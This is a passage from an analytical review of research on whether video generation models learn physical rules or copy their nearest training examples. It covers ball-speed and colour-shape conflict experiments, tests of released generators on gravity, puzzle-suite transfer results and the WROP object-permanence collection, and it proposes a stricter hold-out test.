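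A smaller experiment provides cleaner evidence that variety matters, because it kept the number of videos at 200,000. Kang and colleagues trained generators on videos of balls that were either slow (1 to 1.25 units per second) or fast (3.75 to 4). When the given frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the ball in the generated video tended to slow down or speed up towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, most balls kept their speed. Adding back some of the missing speeds also helped.

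In collisions, the generators likewise did well on new pairs of speeds surrounded by trained pairs and badly on pairs outside the trained region. Their success inside the region doesn't show that they had learned the law of collisions, because a network that smoothly interpolates between its training cases would give nearly the same answers as the law there. Only pairs outside the region can distinguish learning the law from interpolating.

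### Signs of copying

Kang and colleagues argue that their generators rely on the closest training example instead of a general rule. Their main evidence comes from generators trained on balls moving at 2.5 to 4 units per second and tested on slower ones. When all the training balls moved to the right, the slow balls sped up towards the training range. When training also included mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions, some slow balls turned round and went left after the third frame, even though no training video showed a ball changing direction.

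They suggest that a video of a ball going left was sometimes the closest match. It can't have been the closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is nearer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left. But at speed 1 the ball moves less than three pixels over the three given frames, so the two directions may be hard to tell apart. The network could also have been uncertain about the direction without looking up any particular case.

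The size of the errors doesn't show whether the network replaced each unfamiliar speed with the nearest one in its training range. If it did, and the test speeds were evenly spread, it would be wrong by 0.6 on average for balls slower than that range and by 1.25 for faster ones. The measured averages were lower, but they include balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size. They also don't show how many balls' speeds shifted all the way to the nearest trained speed.

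Other results show that the generators don't copy whole videos. In each video of one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, or the red ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The generator correctly handled a test in which both moved. Another training set showed collisions and bounces off a wall in separate videos, and the generator correctly continued a collision that sent a ball into the wall. But when none of the training videos with a bounce contained a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision. If the generators copy, they copy parts of events and join them, which works unless the parts are inconsistent about which objects should be present.

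### Colour against shape

Kang and colleagues made pairs of attributes conflict to find out what makes a training case "close". One training set contained only red balls and blue squares, all moving at constant speed. The first three frames of the test showed a blue ball.

Two rules fit all the training videos, that objects keep their shape and that blue objects are square. The blue ball tests between them, because it should stay a ball under the first rule and become a square under the second. It became a blue square right after the given frames, and a red square became a red ball in the same way. There were no exceptions in 1,400 tests.

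The researchers repeated this with other pairs of attributes and arranged them by which one the generator kept:

colour > size > speed > shape.

For example, when small balls were red and large ones blue in training, a large red ball kept its colour and shrank in all 202 tests. In a control where every ball was red, unusual sizes and speeds caused no such changes, so the conflict between attributes was responsible.

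This order does not always hold. When sizes and speeds covered a continuous range instead of two extremes, most objects kept both, although colour still had a large effect on speed. Kang and colleagues think the generator makes whichever change alters the fewest pixels. Turning a ball into a square affects only the edges, while a new colour affects every pixel of the object. They tested this with blue balls and red rings. Turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole, which changes many pixels, and the generator no longer always kept the colour. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

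This is the same kind of shortcut as the CoinRun agent's, since training never separated colour from shape, just as it never separated the coin from the end of the level. But the generator's failure is more surprising because its training included thousands of examples of objects keeping their shape, and it still followed an accidental regularity instead. For object permanence, this means a generator may show the right number of objects coming out from behind a screen but change what they are.

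### Whether released generators copy the nearest value

Nearest-case copying makes a definite prediction about quantities such as gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, compared it with a second hypothesis, that a generator falls back on one default value:

copying: value in the video = min(requested value, highest familiar value)

default: value in the video = α × requested value + (1 − α) × default value

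Suppose familiar gravity values go up to 15 metres per second squared, the default is 9.8 and α is 0.2. A request for 25 should then produce 15 under the first hypothesis and 12.84 under the second.

Khanbayov and Kurban gave three released generators a starting picture and a written description of the physics, such as a ball falling on the Moon or on Jupiter. They then tracked the object in each video and calculated the physical quantity from its motion. This method recovered the true values almost exactly on simulator videos. The generators produced enough usable videos to compare the two hypotheses in 8 of 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity, and neither hypothesis fitted any of those 8.

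In five of the eight, the value depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the noise the generator starts from. With one seed, the generator CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 whether the request was for 5 or for 15, and with another seed it produced about 7.1. Averaging over seeds would have hidden this pattern.

This is evidence against the view that video generators in general simply copy, but it has little bearing on the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Their generators received three frames, enough to determine a ball's speed, whereas a single picture of a ball in the air contains no information about gravity. A generator that doesn't use the description must get a value for gravity from somewhere else, possibly the seed. Khanbayov and Kurban also showed one generator two frames that implied the strength of gravity, and the ball then barely fell. They tested older models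 on very plain scenes, and could only assume which values were familiar because the training data were unknown.

### Training on many kinds of task

Two later collections of visual puzzles provide better evidence about transfer to new kinds of scene, because they keep whole tasks out of training. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), each task is a program that generates puzzles, such as moving a book into a marked slot or completing a symmetric pattern. The generator Wan2.2 trained further on puzzles from 100 tasks, and a rule-based program then scored its videos on new puzzles from familiar tasks and on 50 tasks that it had never trained on:

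| Training puzzles | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People, for comparison | 0.960 | 0.988 |

More puzzles of the same kinds helped with new tasks, up to about 2,000 per task, and then stopped helping. Copying whole cases can't easily explain the early gain, but part of it may come from a very general lesson, which is to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Wan2.2 often changed the background or swapped objects before this training, and was better at avoiding this afterwards. This improvement raises the score on almost any puzzle, even if the model hasn't learned that puzzle's rule.

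*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 300 tasks and used 250 of them for training, with 5,000 puzzles per task. Across nine image or video generators, training raised scores by an average of 0.401 on familiar tasks and 0.179 on 50 new ones. Xu and colleagues argue that having more kinds of task matters more than having more puzzles. They also tested Wan2.2 on benchmarks made by other groups, including V-ReasonBench, where it scored 10.2 before any puzzle training, 18.1 after training on the older collection and 38.2 after training on the new one.

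Given the plateau on the older collection, extra puzzles alone would probably not have produced this jump. But the new collection had more puzzles as well as more tasks, and many of the new tasks were harder and more visually complex. As with Kang and colleagues' templates, nobody varied the number of tasks while holding the number of puzzles constant.

Xu and colleagues checked for copying by finding the training puzzles most similar to some of the benchmark questions their network had solved. The pictures looked quite different, even when the instructions were related, which rules out near-duplicates in those cases. However, the search relied on other networks to measure similarity, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a generator may treat two scenes as close for reasons this search would miss, such as differing in only a few pixels.

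Others attribute the problem to how generators learn as well as to their data. *Phantom* (2026) argues that generators imitate training cases because they rely on predicting the next frame, and proposes a generator that models hidden physical quantities alongside the picture. This explanation doesn't quite fit Kang and colleagues' generators, which produce all the frames of a clip together.

The training method may matter. Xu and colleagues took one trained generator and trained it further in two ways, using the same 50,000 puzzles from 50 familiar tasks. It scored 0.328 on new tasks when it learned by imitating the correct videos, and 0.377 when it produced its own attempts and a program rewarded the correct ones. However, the second method also let the generator learn from many attempts at each puzzle.

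### A collection for object permanence

Zhang and colleagues apply the same approach to hidden and solid objects. Their collection, called WROP, uses 150 hand-designed programs, here called scene generators, to produce three-dimensional animations:

| Family | Scene generators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving object hidden | 26 | Three balls roll through parallel tunnels |
| Stationary objects hidden | 29 | A screen slides across a row of objects |
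| Object in a container | 35 | A ball under one of several cups that change places |
| Obstruction | 20 | A ball meets a hole that may be too small for it |
| Loss of support | 21 | A trapdoor opens under a ball |
| Collision | 19 | A ball breaks up a rack of six others |

Each scene generator contributes 10,000 five-second animations, and together the generators supply about 2,080 hours. The first half of each animation sets up an event, and the network has to produce the second half. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 16 billion weights on an earlier version of these animations. Their network went through the animations only once, compared with V-JEPA's roughly 2,000 passes through its tutorials, but theirs had already learned from other video.

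The researchers distinguish structural variation, which changes the problem (for instance the number of objects, the path of a ball or the size of a hole), from surface variation, which changes colours, materials and lighting. How many different problems the network trained on depends on how much the structure varied, but the paper gives two accounts of this. It describes structure as varying systematically from one animation to the next, but elsewhere it describes the random seed as changing only the surface, with the geometry and physical mechanism kept as designed. If the second account is right, some sets of 10,000 animations may contain little more than one event with different colours, materials and lighting.

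This difference affects what we can conclude from a correct answer. In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable turns 180 degrees. The network correctly lifted the cup at the back. If every training example of this scene had the same starting position and the same turn, the network could have learned "lift the cup at the back" without keeping track of the ball. Testing it with a 90-degree turn would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

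### What first place among four shows

Twenty people compared the trained network with 13 other models. They saw the first half of an animation and its description, then two anonymous continuations, and chose the better one. Zhang and colleagues converted the choices into ratings like those of chess players, in which the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

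Four of the models continue a video from its last frame, which is the most natural way to take this test:

| Continuation model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on WROP | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| Grok Imagine | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | 1,453 | 1,364–1,546 |
| MAGI-1 | 1,248 | 1,137–1,316 |

The gap between the first two means that the first would win about 78% of comparisons with the second. The order at the top is fairly secure even though the study was small, with 361 comparisons between different models, or about four per pair. Among all 14 models, the trained network came third, behind two that generate the whole scene from scratch using the video and the description.

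The ranking does not show how much of this success came from the training. Zhang and colleagues didn't rank the same network as it was before training, and they acknowledge that the continuation models differ in design. The judges were also asked to consider the description, the naturalness of the motion and object permanence together. A network that had learned how these animations look, and when the main event happens, could win comparisons for that reason.

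The test consists of two new animations from each of the 150 scene generators used in training. This makes it an ordinary held-out test for the trained network, but the other models didn't train on WROP, so the scenes may be quite unfamiliar to them. Wan 3.0 Prime's first place on containers is therefore better evidence of a general ability than the trained network's third place, though Wan's training data may have included similar scenes. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the network on scenes from a generator they had left out of training.

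Even on familiar kinds of scene, the training had mixed results. The network came first with stationary hidden objects but fifth with obstructions and eighth with collisions. These ranks rest on few comparisons, but they suggest 190,000 animations of collisions were not enough to put the network ahead of models without that training.

### Leaving out every container

A much stronger test using WROP would be to train the network without any container scenes and then test it on all 35 container generators. This would mean removing the container family and also similar scenes in other families, such as a ball entering a lidded box, a cabinet whose doors close and a dome that comes down over objects. Extra animations from the remaining scene generators could replace them to keep the total the same.

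The network has surely seen containers in its earlier training on other video, so its score has to be compared with two others, one from before any training on WROP and one from after training on everything. The share of the improvement that carries over is

(score without containers in training − score before training) / (score with containers in training − score before training).

With hypothetical scores of 50%, 30% and 80%, the share would be 20/50, or 0.4. The scores should measure whether the object ends up in the right place, not which video people prefer. The recorded positions in WROP make this possible. The test should also include pairs that look alike but end differently, such as a ball that stays in the box and one that leaves before the lid closes. V-JEPA 2's container training had such controls, but they were familiar from training.

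WROP would also suit the experiment suggested by the regression results, which would divide a fixed total of clips among different numbers of scene generators, such as 10 or 100. The researchers would need to repeat this with different sets of 10, because one set might include the scenes most like a container. They would also need to vary the structure within each scene generator by a known amount. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether 10,000 animations of a ball in a tunnel count as one case, 10,000 cases, or some number in between.
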